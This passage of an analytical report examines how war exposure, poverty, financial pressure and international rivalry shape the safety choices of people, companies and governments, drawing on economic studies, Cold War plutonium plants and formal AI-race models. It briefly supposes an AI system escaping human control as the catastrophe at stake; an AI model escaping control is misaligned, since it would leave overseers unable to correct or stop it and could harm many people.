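*The Impact of Exposure to Armed Conflict on Risk and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Kibris and Uler, 2023), an earlier version of the research, separated general exposure to conflict from direct trauma. Men became more tolerant of risk if more combatants had died in their district while they served there. But men who had been wounded, or had seen others killed or hurt, became extremely risk-averse. The finding about trauma is less certain, because the lottery decided where men served but not which of them got hurt. The 2025 version replaces the earlier one and doesn't report a separate result for trauma in its main text.

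### Why the studies disagree

The studies compared different groups at different times after the violence:

| Country | Comparison | Time since the violence | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | Communities with more and fewer deaths | 6 to 16 years | Real money |
| Afghanistan | People near and far from attacks, with and without a reminder of fear | Less than 1 year to 9 years | Hypothetical |
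| Kenya | People interviewed before and after | Less than 2 years | Hypothetical |
| Turkey | Conscripts sent to the conflict zone and elsewhere | 8 to 35 years | Two men paid |

A study's choice of comparison can reverse its result. Suppose 30% of people accept a gamble before a war, and afterwards 25% accept it in villages that were attacked and 20% in villages that escaped. A study comparing the attacked and spared villages would find that violence makes people take more risks, while one comparing the country before and after the war would find the opposite. Jakiela and Ozier suggest that something like this could explain why their results differ from those in Burundi, if people who narrowly escape violence become more cautious.

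That can't easily explain the Turkish results, because the comparison group had served outside the conflict zone and lived far from it. But a soldier has training, weapons and comrades, and may come home feeling more capable, whereas a civilian hiding from a riot has little control over what happens.

How soon people were interviewed after the violence may also matter, since the Kenyan interviews came soonest. Studies of natural disasters show no clear pattern over time, though. According to Callen and colleagues, one study found that people who fled Hurricane Katrina were more willing to take risks but that this faded within a year, while a study of other disasters found greater caution up to nine years later.

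The studies also disagree about patience, which could matter at least as much for preventing AI catastrophe, because people pay for prevention now and benefit later. Voors and colleagues found that people exposed to violence were less willing to wait for a larger payment, whereas Kıbrıs and colleagues found that veterans of the conflict zone were slightly more willing to wait.

### Whether people have a limited supply of worry

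The "finite pool of worry" is the hypothesis that people can worry about only so much at once, so concern about one danger reduces concern about others. Unlike background risk, this effect doesn't require the new danger to threaten a person's own life or savings, so a distant war that filled the news could reduce demand for AI safety.

A pandemic or an invasion is a useful test of how external threat affects concern about other dangers, because it arrives suddenly and leaves a long-term danger such as climate change about as serious as before. But the result depends on the survey question. If researchers ask people to name the most important problem facing their country, fewer people will almost certainly name climate change once a war begins, even if everyone is as worried about it as before. It is better to ask the same people, before and after the war starts, how worried they are about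 climate change.

Even a clear result for climate change might not apply to AI. Many people have had decades to form a view about the climate, and a firmly held concern may survive a new crisis better than a more recent concern about AI. Worry also differs from willingness to pay. Someone could lose interest in AI during a war and still support safety rules that cost them nothing.

Fear can also spread from one subject to another. Callen and colleagues describe a survey of 973 Americans after the 11 September 2001 attacks. People who had just written about what frightened them most thought further attacks were more likely. If fear makes people more pessimistic about dangers in general, a war might increase their concern about AI.

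Governments' limited attention may hold back AI regulation more than a lack of public worry does. A minister dealing with an invasion has less time for it, however worried the public is.

### From individual choices to national policy

These experiments all measured how people gamble with sums ranging from a few days' wages or less to about a month's pay, not what they would pay to lower their risk of death. In the formula, VSL depends heavily on how much better it is to be alive than dead, which gambles over money can't measure. The Turkish veterans took more risks in the experiment and were more likely to have tried to start a business, but they were no less likely to buy private health insurance. They were also slightly poorer, though, which could affect whether they bought insurance.

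The experiments also offered a clearly safe option, which a threatened government may not have. Releasing a powerful AI system early could cause an accident, but delaying it could leave the country weaker than its enemy. In Afghanistan, frightened people placed more value on certainty but took more risks when no option was certain. If governments behaved the same way, which these experiments can't show, a threatened government might pay a lot for guaranteed safety but take more risks when no guarantee was available.

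A more cautious public may not ask for safer AI. After an attack, voters who want protection may prefer a larger army, or military AI that is ready sooner. The Kenyan results could therefore predict either more spending on AI safety or less, depending on which danger people think is greater.

The theory of financial background risk probably applies to governments better than the experiments do. A finance ministry that may have to pay for a war next year has good reason to keep money in reserve, and it could cut AI safety research to do so. It has less reason to cut safety measures that cost the government little, such as requiring companies to report accidents.

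According to the theory of background mortality risk, a government that would lose everything if conquered should be willing to pay as much for AI safety under threat of conquest as without it. Such a government is like a person without heirs, because its savings would be worth nothing to it after defeat. But the theory assumes that the danger of conquest and the danger from AI are independent, and they aren't if delaying an AI system makes defeat more likely.

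## How states and companies have treated safety when poor or under pressure

Governments and companies have a long record of dealing with floods, road traffic, nuclear plants and dangerous machinery, sometimes while poor, afraid of an enemy or a creditor, or both. Natural disasters and road deaths mostly show the effect of wealth, because foreign enemies have little influence on building codes or speed limits. The plutonium plants of the early Cold War show the effect of a military threat on a rich country and a much poorer one.

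### Natural disasters

Between 1980 and 2002, India had 14 major earthquakes, which killed 32,117 people, while the United States had 18, which killed 143. The economist Matthew Kahn made this comparison in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005). Using data from 73 countries, he found that rich countries have no fewer natural disasters than poor ones but lose fewer people in them.

Institutions matter as well as income. Kahn found fewer disaster deaths in democracies and in countries with better institutions, and Costa (2012), in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, also links low inequality and low corruption to fewer deaths. Building codes, for example, don't protect people if inspectors take bribes to ignore them. But rich countries also tend to be democratic and less corrupt, so it is hard to tell how many of the lives saved are due to wealth.

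Risk doesn't always fall as a country gets richer. Kellenberg and Mobarak (2008), in *Does rising income increase or decrease damage risk from natural disasters?*, found that it first rises with income for some disasters, up to these levels of GDP per person:

- $5,044 for floods
- $4,688 for windstorms
- $3,360 for landslides

Kellenberg and Mobarak attribute the rise to people's own choices, such as where to live. For example, a family that can finally afford a coastal house may accept the danger of storms in return for a better job nearby. They found no such pattern for earthquakes or extreme temperatures, where exposure depends less on choice.

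The pattern also depends on a country's exposure to natural hazards. Schumacher and Strobl (2008), in *Economic development and losses due to natural disasters*, found the same rise and fall in losses as countries with low or medium hazards got richer, but in countries with high hazards, losses fell at first and then rose.

Protection can encourage people to take more risk. According to *Economic growth and risk taking* (2013), investment in disaster protection has greatly reduced deaths, but economic losses have grown at least as fast as the economy in rich and poor countries alike. A town that builds a flood wall may then put houses behind it. Similarly, a country could spend more on monitoring AI and then trust AI with more dangerous work.

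### Road deaths

Deaths on the road are a better test of how one country changes as it grows, because many countries have counted them for decades. Kopits and Cropper (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, studied 88 countries between 1963 and 1999. They split the death rate into two parts:

*deaths per person = vehicles per person × deaths per vehicle*

As countries grow richer, they have more vehicles, and above a very low level of income, each vehicle causes fewer deaths. Kopits and Cropper estimate that as India's income per person rises from $1,200 to $4,400, deaths per 100,000 vehicles fall by two-thirds, from 360 to 120. But in their model vehicles per person grow about fivefold, so deaths per person still rise by roughly 70%.

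In Kopits and Cropper's preferred version of the model, road deaths per person peak at an income of about $8,600, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Other versions put the peak anywhere from $4,825 to $10,784. The number of vehicles per person never falls as incomes rise, so the decline after the peak comes entirely from fewer deaths per vehicle. Kopits and Cropper suggest that this is partly because people who used to walk now travel in vehicles, which protect them in a crash. Safer cars, better roads and changing attitudes to risk may also contribute, but only some of the decline reflects a greater demand for safety.

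Road safety depends on more than income, and countries with similar incomes can have very different records. Between 1975 and 1998, the road death rate fell by 63% in Canada and by 27% in the United States. With income held constant, road death rates fell over time in rich countries but rose in India, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa.

Kopits and Cropper also forecast 1.2 million road deaths in 2020, close to the current figure of about 1.19 million a year in WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). The match is partly luck, because they started from a low estimate of 723,000 deaths in 2000 and expected a 66% increase. Global News, citing an earlier WHO study, reported that the worldwide total had instead fallen over about a decade. Developing countries as a group may therefore have done better than the historical link between income and road deaths implied.

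Low- and middle-income countries still have 92% of the world's road deaths but about 60% of its vehicles, according to the WHO. That is nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle as in rich countries.

### Nuclear plants with and without a military deadline

Four nuclear sites combine wealth and threat in different ways:

| | Racing to make a bomb | Producing electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Richer country | Hanford, United States | Loviisa, Finland |
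| Poorer country | Mayak, Soviet Union | Kozloduy, Bulgaria |

Hanford, in Washington State, made the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and Mayak, in the southern Urals, made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949. The United States was then about three times as rich per person as the Soviet Union, which had lost some 27 million people in the Second World War. Both governments feared falling behind an enemy.

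To extract plutonium, workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid, which released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid and can cause cancer there. Half of the iodine decays every eight days, so a plant can remove most of the danger just by waiting. In 1945 Hanford's managers were in a hurry and let the fuel cool for only a few weeks. A later government-funded study estimated that Hanford released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1972, roughly three-quarters of it in 1945. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, released fewer than 20 curies of iodine-131.)

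After the war, the plant's managers let the fuel cool for longer and later installed filters, and releases fell sharply. The United States was about as rich in 1947 as in 1945, so wealth can't explain the change. This is good evidence that wartime urgency had made the plant less safe, although experience and better equipment also helped reduce the releases.

Hanford's health staff knew that iodine collected in the thyroid, and they measured it on plants around the site, but nobody warned residents. In December 1949, three months after the Soviet test, Hanford deliberately dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, apparently to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The fuel contained about 600 times as much iodine-131 as it would have after 90 days. The experiment released roughly 8,000 curies, and the public did not learn of it until 1986.

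Mayak treated its workers and neighbours worse. Between 1949 and 1956 it poured waste containing about 2.75 million curies into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. After surveys in 1951 found severe contamination, the managers sent most of the waste to a lake, and over the following years the authorities moved about 7,500 people away. In 1957 a tank of stored waste exploded after its cooling failed, contaminating a long strip of countryside. The Soviet government didn't admit this until 1989.

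Poverty made the Soviet Union's rush to build an atomic bomb more dangerous for workers at the Mayak plutonium plant. When parts of the plant's first reactor corroded in early 1949, the country didn't have enough uranium to refuel it, so workers took out the radioactive fuel and sorted it for reuse. Many received very high doses. In the worst years, workers in the most exposed parts of the plant averaged about one sievert a year, 50 times today's usual limit. Doses at Hanford, the American plutonium plant, were a small fraction of that.

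But the Soviet Union was a dictatorship as well as a poor country. It used prisoners to build Mayak, and neither workers nor villagers could vote out the people responsible or take them to court. Hanford's advantage over Mayak was also smaller outside the plant. The historian Kate Brown estimates in *Plutopia* (2013) that each plant released at least 200 million curies into its surroundings over four decades. The comparison suggests that secrecy and military pressure can make even a rich democracy careless about its citizens' safety.

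Money seems to have made more difference when there was no military deadline. In the 1970s, Finland and Bulgaria bought reactors from the Soviet Union. Finland, which was much richer, housed its two reactors at Loviisa in containment based on an American design and added Western control systems. Bulgaria ran its first reactors at Kozloduy, an older model from the same family, without full containment. Western governments later helped pay to make Soviet-built reactors safer. Finland also had an independent regulator and a free press, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wealth either.

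A rich country at peace can still neglect a serious danger. In 2008, engineers working for the company that ran Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant's defences. The company did not raise the defences before the 2011 disaster. A commission set up by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government, not a lack of money.

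### Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause

Companies have a reason to neglect safety that has no exact equivalent for countries. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people and companies that are "judgment-proof", meaning they can't pay the full damages a court awards for an accident they cause.

Suppose an accident would do harm *h*, a company has assets *w*, and a safety measure costing *c* would lower the chance of an accident by *d*. If the company cares only about money and must pay for any harm it can afford to pay for, it adopts the measure when

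*c < d × (the smaller of w and h)*

If the accident would do $100 million of harm and a $1.5 million measure would cut its probability from 5% to 1%, the measure prevents $4 million of expected harm and is well worth its cost. But a company with few assets would still reject it:

| Company's assets | Expected liability avoided | Adopts the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.4 million | No |
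| $50 million | $2 million | Yes |
| $200 million | $4 million | Yes |

The poorest company can afford the safety measure but rejects it because most of the benefit would go to victims whom it could never have compensated. Shavell (2005) adds that people in this position will also take up dangerous activities too often, because they don't pay for all the harm they cause. Two possible remedies are minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance.

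Texas tried the second remedy with a 2001 law that made oil and gas companies buy insurance for damage beyond what their own assets would cover. Insurers based premiums partly on each driller's safety record, according to the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small companies caused substantially less environmental damage after the law and also produced less. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. This supports Shavell's theory, because the law changed what small companies would have to pay for without making them any richer.

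Rich companies can avoid liability too, by giving dangerous work to a subsidiary or contractor with few assets. When it became clear that a 1990 American law would remove limits on liability for oil spills, some shippers and oil owners began looking for ways to reduce their exposure.

The largest AI disasters would do more harm than any company could pay for, which makes every company judgment-proof. At $10 million per life, an accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. A large developer has a stronger reason than a small one to prevent a $1 billion accident, because it could be made to pay more of the damages, but a global catastrophe would bankrupt both long before they had paid for it. Insurance wouldn't solve this, because no insurer could pay either.

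### Profits, debt and accidents

Companies may also cut safety because they are short of money now. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the yearly accidents of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their profits the year before. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had about 7% fewer accidents the next year (3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42).

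The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This suggests that changes in profit matter in their own right, rather than just reflecting that good managers make more money and fewer mistakes.

The effect was strongest for the smaller airlines, which had 2% to 3% fewer accidents for each extra percentage point of margin. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are rare enough that this difference could be chance, so Rose also looked at less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986. Small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents for each extra point of margin, while large airlines reported more as their profits rose. Airlines may differ in how honestly they report, however. To explain the difference, Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may give them less freedom to cut back on safety.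 If the second explanation is right, strict enforcement can weaken the link between a company's finances and its safety.

A later study of 133 American airlines found a different pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest between 1990 and 2007 when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10% by which an airline's profits missed or exceeded its target, its chance of an accident was 7% lower. This may be because airlines close to a target are the most tempted to save a little on safety to hit it, in which case even companies that aren't poor can feel financial pressure.

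*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) studied injuries at American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation higher, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher relative to the average rate. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher.

Something other than debt might explain the injuries. Companies with heavy machinery, for instance, can borrow against it and also have more accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to their safety: a temporary tax break in 2004 on money brought home from abroad, the financial crisis, and large swings in oil prices. On average, a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow lowered injuries by 8% to 12%. Hidden differences between companies could have distorted any one of these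 results, but are less likely to have distorted all three in the same direction.

Cutting safety doesn't seem to have been good business in the long run. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation increase in injuries was associated with a 6.1% lower company value. But they also call a high level of safety "a luxury that a resource-constrained firm cannot afford". The benefits of safety come slowly and are hard to measure, so a company that needs cash this year may cut it anyway.

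Budget pressure can have the same effect inside a rich company. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 workers at a Texas City refinery owned by BP, one of the world's largest oil companies. Cohn and Wardlaw note that government investigators partly blamed the explosion on a decision not to replace a worn valve, and that the investigators traced that decision to cost-cutting.

Most other studies also find worse safety at financially weaker companies. Cohn and Wardlaw cite research that found more deaths in Chinese coal mines at companies with more debt, and more safety violations at roadside inspections of American trucking companies with a lower stock-market value. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found more injuries and illnesses after companies broke the terms of their loans, which lets creditors press them to cut costs. One earlier study found fewer safety violations at companies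 with more debt, but its sample was small, and inspectors' findings can miss changes in injuries.

### When a boom makes work more dangerous

Companies can become less safe when business is good, so shortage of money doesn't fully explain poor safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that in American metal mines, each 1% increase in the price of the metal a mine produced led to about 0.15% more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker. A 50% price rise would therefore mean about 6% more.

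Their model explains why theory can't predict this in advance. Let *A* be the number of accidents, *p* the price of the metal, *q* the mine's output, *T* safety training and *E* safety equipment. A higher price changes the number of accidents by

*dA/dp = (∂A/∂q)·(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂T)·(dT/dq)·(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂E)·(dE/dp)*

When a mine's output becomes more valuable, the mine works harder and more accidents happen. It also cuts back on safety training, because each hour of training means more lost revenue, and this raises accidents further. Better finances reduce accidents because the mine can buy more safety equipment. In practice, the pressure to produce outweighed the extra money, and accidents rose.

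A 1% price rise also led to 0.13% more safety violations at the mines, and to 0.05% more violations that inspectors judged negligent or deliberate, so tired workers weren't the only cause of the increase in injuries.

Charles and colleagues then separated the effect of extra money from the effect of pressure to produce by looking at mines whose parent companies also own mines producing other metals. If the price of copper rises, the parent has more cash to spend at its gold mine, but an hour of lost work there costs no more than before. In such cases, the mine's injury rate fell. So extra money makes a company safer if the reward for producing faster stays the same.

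During an AI boom, a company has more money for safety research but also more to lose by delaying a release, like a copper mine when copper prices are high. A grant restricted to safety would be more like the gold mine.

### How much of this applies to AI

Hanford is probably the closest match for a decision to release an AI system early. Waiting for fuel to cool needed little new technology. The main drawback was the delay, which the managers were unwilling to accept during the war. A government that saw AI as essential to its survival might similarly refuse a few more months of testing, even if it could easily afford them.

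The income levels at which road deaths or flood damage peak don't apply to AI, because they depend on things like how many people own cars and where they build their houses. People have also had many chances to learn from these hazards. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, and even airlines, with about three accidents per million departures in the early 1980s, had enough accidents for regulators and insurers to learn from. Small AI failures, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, may also provide many chances to learn. But if an AI system escaped human control, a country or company might not get a second chance.

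Most of the harm in these cases also fell on the country or company that took the risk, or on people close to it. An airline loses passengers when a plane crashes, and an unsafe factory loses workers and value. Those losses gave managers an incentive to be careful, but many still cut safety when short of money or in a hurry. That incentive would be weaker for an AI catastrophe that mostly harmed people elsewhere.

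## How rivalry changes the amount of safety that countries choose

A country can value safety highly and still cut it, because caution raises the chance that a rival wins. Suppose a government can release a powerful AI system now, with a 10% chance of disaster, or test it for another year and lower that chance to 2%. It values a safe success at 100 and a disaster at zero. With no rival, it should test the system, because the expected value is 98 with testing and 90 without it.

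Suppose that a year of testing gives another country a 50% chance of releasing its own system first, and that the rival's system has a 10% chance of causing the same disaster. If the government values its rival's success at 95, testing is worth 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 95, or about 92, and is still the better choice. If it fears the rival and values the rival's success at only 30, testing is worth 62.5, so it should release the system at once. The government is equally rich in both cases and thinks disaster equally bad.

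*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Economists and philosophers have modeled such races to work out how much risk competitors would accept and what would reduce the pressure to accept it.

### The basic race model

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *x* between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *x − s*, wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

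A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at *1 − E*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. *E* is enmity. If *E* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *E* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below *s − Δ*, so winning would be worth about *s − Δ* to it. Losing would be worth *(1 − E)s*. The follower accepts defeat only if losing is at least as good, which means that the leader's safety can be no higher than

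*s = Δ/E*

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.3, the leader can be completely safe and still win. If enmity is 0.9 and the lead is the same, the highest safety level at which it can still win is 0.33, which leaves a two-in-three chance of disaster.

Teams might also know only their own capability, or not even that. Early in a field, for example, a laboratory may know how many researchers it has but not whether its approach can work. With *n* teams that know nothing, cutting safety by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s·E*. The cost is a higher risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability *1/n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

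*s = μ/(E·n)*

or the team chooses full safety if this is above 1. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses *s = x/(E·n − E + 1)*, again up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams are more careful.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
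| Two teams, *E* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *E* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *E* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *E* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *E* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. So does a higher *μ*, because teams then differ more in capability and can gain less by skimping on safety. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, although it can reduce the risk slightly when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Many later models have only two players, so they may understate the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that companies and smaller states could also join a race between the United States and China.

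### Why more information can make a race more dangerous

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know nothing about any team's strength, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks with safety than a team that doesn't know whether it is weak or strong.

Knowing the rivals' capabilities as well can increase the danger. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If they know everyone's, any close race is dangerous, even between two strong teams. But when enmity and *μ* are both low, as in the last row, teams are safer if they know everyone's capabilities than if they know only their own.

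In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two countries have scores *k₁* and *k₂*, the first wins with probability

*e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))*

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A country that is ahead by 0.1 wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and 99% of the time if *m* is 50.

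In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, openness makes the race safer, because a country that learns it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up. Secrecy can also lead a country to race to close a gap that doesn't exist, as the United States did when it overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s. Emery-Xu and colleagues think *m* is low early in research, when nobody knows what will work, and rises as the goal gets closer. Openness would then make the race safer at first but might make it more dangerous near the end.

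In both models, countries choose their safety level once, but secrecy looks worse if they can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. The longer a firm can hide new capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to break an unspoken truce. AI companies' practice of using new models internally before release could create such a delay.

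### Adding wealth to the race

The payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model don't depend on how rich people are, so the model can't show whether wealth would make a race safer. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026) combines their race with Jones's rule for when a single planner should stop using a dangerous AI. The paper is a draft bachelor's thesis, dated February 2026 and still unfinished in places, but its main result is simple enough to check by hand.

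The model uses these quantities:

- *a* is the amount of AI use. One unit corresponds to a year of use in Jones's model.
- *g* is the growth in consumption from each unit of use.
- *σ* is the hazard rate, the risk of extinction from each unit of use.
- *ū* is the utility of life at today's level of consumption. It measures how highly people already value being alive.
- *b* is enmity, here the share of the winner's consumption that the loser has to do without.
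- *Δ* is the leader's head start, in units of AI use.

With log utility (γ = 1), people who survive have utility *ū + g·a*, and they survive with probability *e^(−σa)*. A planner with no rival makes the product of these as large as possible, which gives

*a(planner) = 1/σ − ū/g*

In a race, the leader also has to use enough AI to discourage the follower. To overtake, the follower would have to use *Δ* more units than the leader, which would multiply everyone's chance of survival by *e^(−σΔ)*. The follower is indifferent between overtaking and losing when

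*(ū + g·a)·e^(−σΔ) = ū + g·a + ln(1 − b)*

Solving for *a* gives the amount of AI that the leader uses in the race:

*a(race) = −ln(1 − b) / (g·(1 − e^(−σΔ))) − ū/g*

If this is less than the planner would use, the leader can choose the planner's level and still win. Otherwise, the race causes an excess of

*a(race) − a(planner) = −ln(1 − b) / (g·(1 − e^(−σΔ))) − 1/σ*

The term *ū* has dropped out, so the extra AI use that the race causes stays the same when both countries get richer and value life more highly, even though they use less AI with or without a race. Less enmity or a larger lead reduces this extra use. This is a reason to treat wealth and security separately, since in this model wealth makes countries more cautious in general but no less inclined to outdo each other.

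### A worked example

Currie takes most of the numbers from Jones. Each unit of AI use adds 10% to consumption (*g* = 0.1) and carries a 1% risk of extinction (*σ* = 0.01), and a year of life is worth six years of consumption (*ū* = 6). The loser gets 30% less than the winner (*b* = 0.3), and the leader is 1.8 units ahead (*Δ* = 1.8).

The planner stops after 1/0.01 − 6/0.1 = 40 units. In the race, −ln(0.7) is 0.357 and 1 − e^(−0.018) is 0.0178, so the leader continues to about 200 − 60 = 140 units (rounded down to 139 in the draft). The chance of survival is about 0.67 for the planner and 0.25 in the race. These probabilities are misprinted in the draft as 0.67% and 0.25%.

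The table changes one number at a time:

| | Planner's use | Use in the race | Excess | Survival with planner | Survival in the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 140 | 100 | 67% | 25% |
| Life valued more highly (*ū* = 10) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 37% |
| Less enmity (*b* = 0.2) | 40 | 65 | 25 | 67% | 52% |
| Larger lead (*Δ* = 2.7) | 40 | 74 | 34 | 67% | 48% |

When *ū* is 10, the planner wouldn't use the AI at all, but the race still goes on to 100 units. Greater wealth raises the chance of surviving the race from 25% to 37%. But the race multiplies the chance of survival by 0.37 in both cases, which lowers it by 63 percentage points for the richer countries and 42 for the poorer ones.

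Growing wealth also raises the chance of survival slowly. With log utility, as in Jones's model, people would have to become 55 times as rich for *ū* to rise from 6 to 10. Cutting enmity from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the chance of survival by more than that increase in *ū* does.

The race leaves both countries worse off. In the starting case, the leader's expected utility is 4.9, compared with 6 if nobody used AI. The leader would get about 6.5 if it let the follower win after 40 units, but the follower would have to trust the leader to stay out.

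*b* is hard to estimate. Currie bases a rough estimate on Japan, which lost the Second World War and by 1980 had an income per person of about 77% of America's. The winner of an AI race might be far less generous, or the loser might fear that it would be, and either would make *b* much higher.

### How far the result holds

Wealth cancels out only until countries are rich enough that the planner would use no AI. Beyond that point, getting richer shrinks the excess, because use in the race keeps falling while the planner's use stays at zero. In the starting case with log utility, the race would end completely only if both countries were more than a million times as rich.

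These results depend heavily on the curvature of utility (γ). If γ is 2, *ū* still cancels out, but Currie's formulas give 4.5 units for the planner, with 96% survival, and 12.7 in the race, with 88% survival. Countries about 3.6 times as rich wouldn't race at all. So it is reasonable to expect growth to calm an AI race if γ is 2, but not if it is close to 1.

One step in the draft is questionable because it counts the extra risk the follower would take by using *Δ* more units of AI but leaves out the extra growth, although the draft's definition of the winner's payoff includes both. With the growth included, the race continues to about 239 units instead of 140. Wealth still cancels out, but the leader would need a head start of about 29 units, instead of 3.6, to win at the planner's level, so a modest lead is less likely to solve the problem.

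In this model, each extra unit of AI is equally dangerous, and the follower gives up because both countries have become so rich that winning hardly matters to it. Currie also doubts that real rivals would give up for this reason, and expects that a follower would more likely give up because each further step was more dangerous than the last.

### When one country is poorer than the other

The worked example assumes that both countries are equally rich. If they aren't, the amount of AI used in the race depends on the follower's wealth, because the leader has to continue until the follower gives up. The leader's own wealth doesn't make the race any safer. For example, if *ū* is 10 in the leading country and 6 in the follower, the leader would like to use no AI but still has to use 140 units.

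A poorer follower makes the race more dangerous. Currie replaces *ū* in the formula with *ū + ln(c)*, where *c* is the follower's consumption as a fraction of the leader's. If *c* is one-sixth, the leader has to use about 18 more units, and the chance of survival falls from 25% to 21%. This supports the argument that poorer countries will take more risks with AI, but the effect is small compared with that of enmity. Like Jones's argument that poor people would gamble more, the result holds only if the value of a statistical life rises faster than income.

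Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled races between countries that differ in how much they think a disaster would harm them. They had democracies and autocracies in mind, but income could have a similar effect if richer people feel they have more to lose. In the model, races are safer when countries expect a disaster to harm them more, and a careful country chooses less safety against a careless rival than against another careful one.

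### Whether a larger lead makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that this isn't always so. They studied countries that can use a risky technology now or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. The country behind waits unless it catches up, provided that enmity is moderate or it isn't very capable. But if enmity is high and it is fairly close behind, it may take the risk of using the technology before it understands it.

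In the second case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up, because it no longer has to take risks to have a chance of winning. A moderate lead over a hostile and capable rival can therefore be more dangerous than a tie. A lead may make the race safer only if it is large enough that the rival gives up.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* reaches a similar conclusion about money, using a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Giving one developer a small subsidy can make disaster more likely, because its competitor puts less into safety to keep up. A large enough subsidy can make the probability of disaster as low as one likes, because the competitor can no longer win and the subsidised developer can afford to spend heavily on safety.

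That result assumes the prize doesn't depend on how capable the winner's system is. A government that wanted more capable AI for its own sake might spend the subsidy on performance even after its rivals had dropped out.

Wealth can give a country a lead over its rivals as well as make it more cautious. But in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, capability depends on things like GDP and military spending, not on income per person.

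### Whether a rich country can also afford to race for longer

A country that becomes richer can spend more on safety, but it can also spend more on winning. During the space race, for example, the United States spent more than 4% of its federal budget on NASA between 1964 and 1966. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* shows when more computing power for everyone would make a race more dangerous. If *Xₛ* is computing power spent on safety and *Xₚ* is computing power spent on performance, then performance and safety are

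*p = B·Xₚ^β*

*s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)*

Here *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* describe how productive the computing power is, *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and *θ* is the safety tax. When *θ* is high, better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe.

If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of *2^(α − θβ)*. When *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the odds improve by 19% if *θ* is 0.5 but get 16% worse if *θ* is 1.5, even though the developer has doubled its spending on safety. When identical developers compete, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely whenever *θ* is above *α/β*. This last result comes from solving the model at many settings, not from a general proof.

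Nobody knows what *θ* is for the most capable AI systems. If it is high, economic growth that makes computing power cheaper for everyone would increase the danger, unless countries shifted a larger share of their spending to safety.

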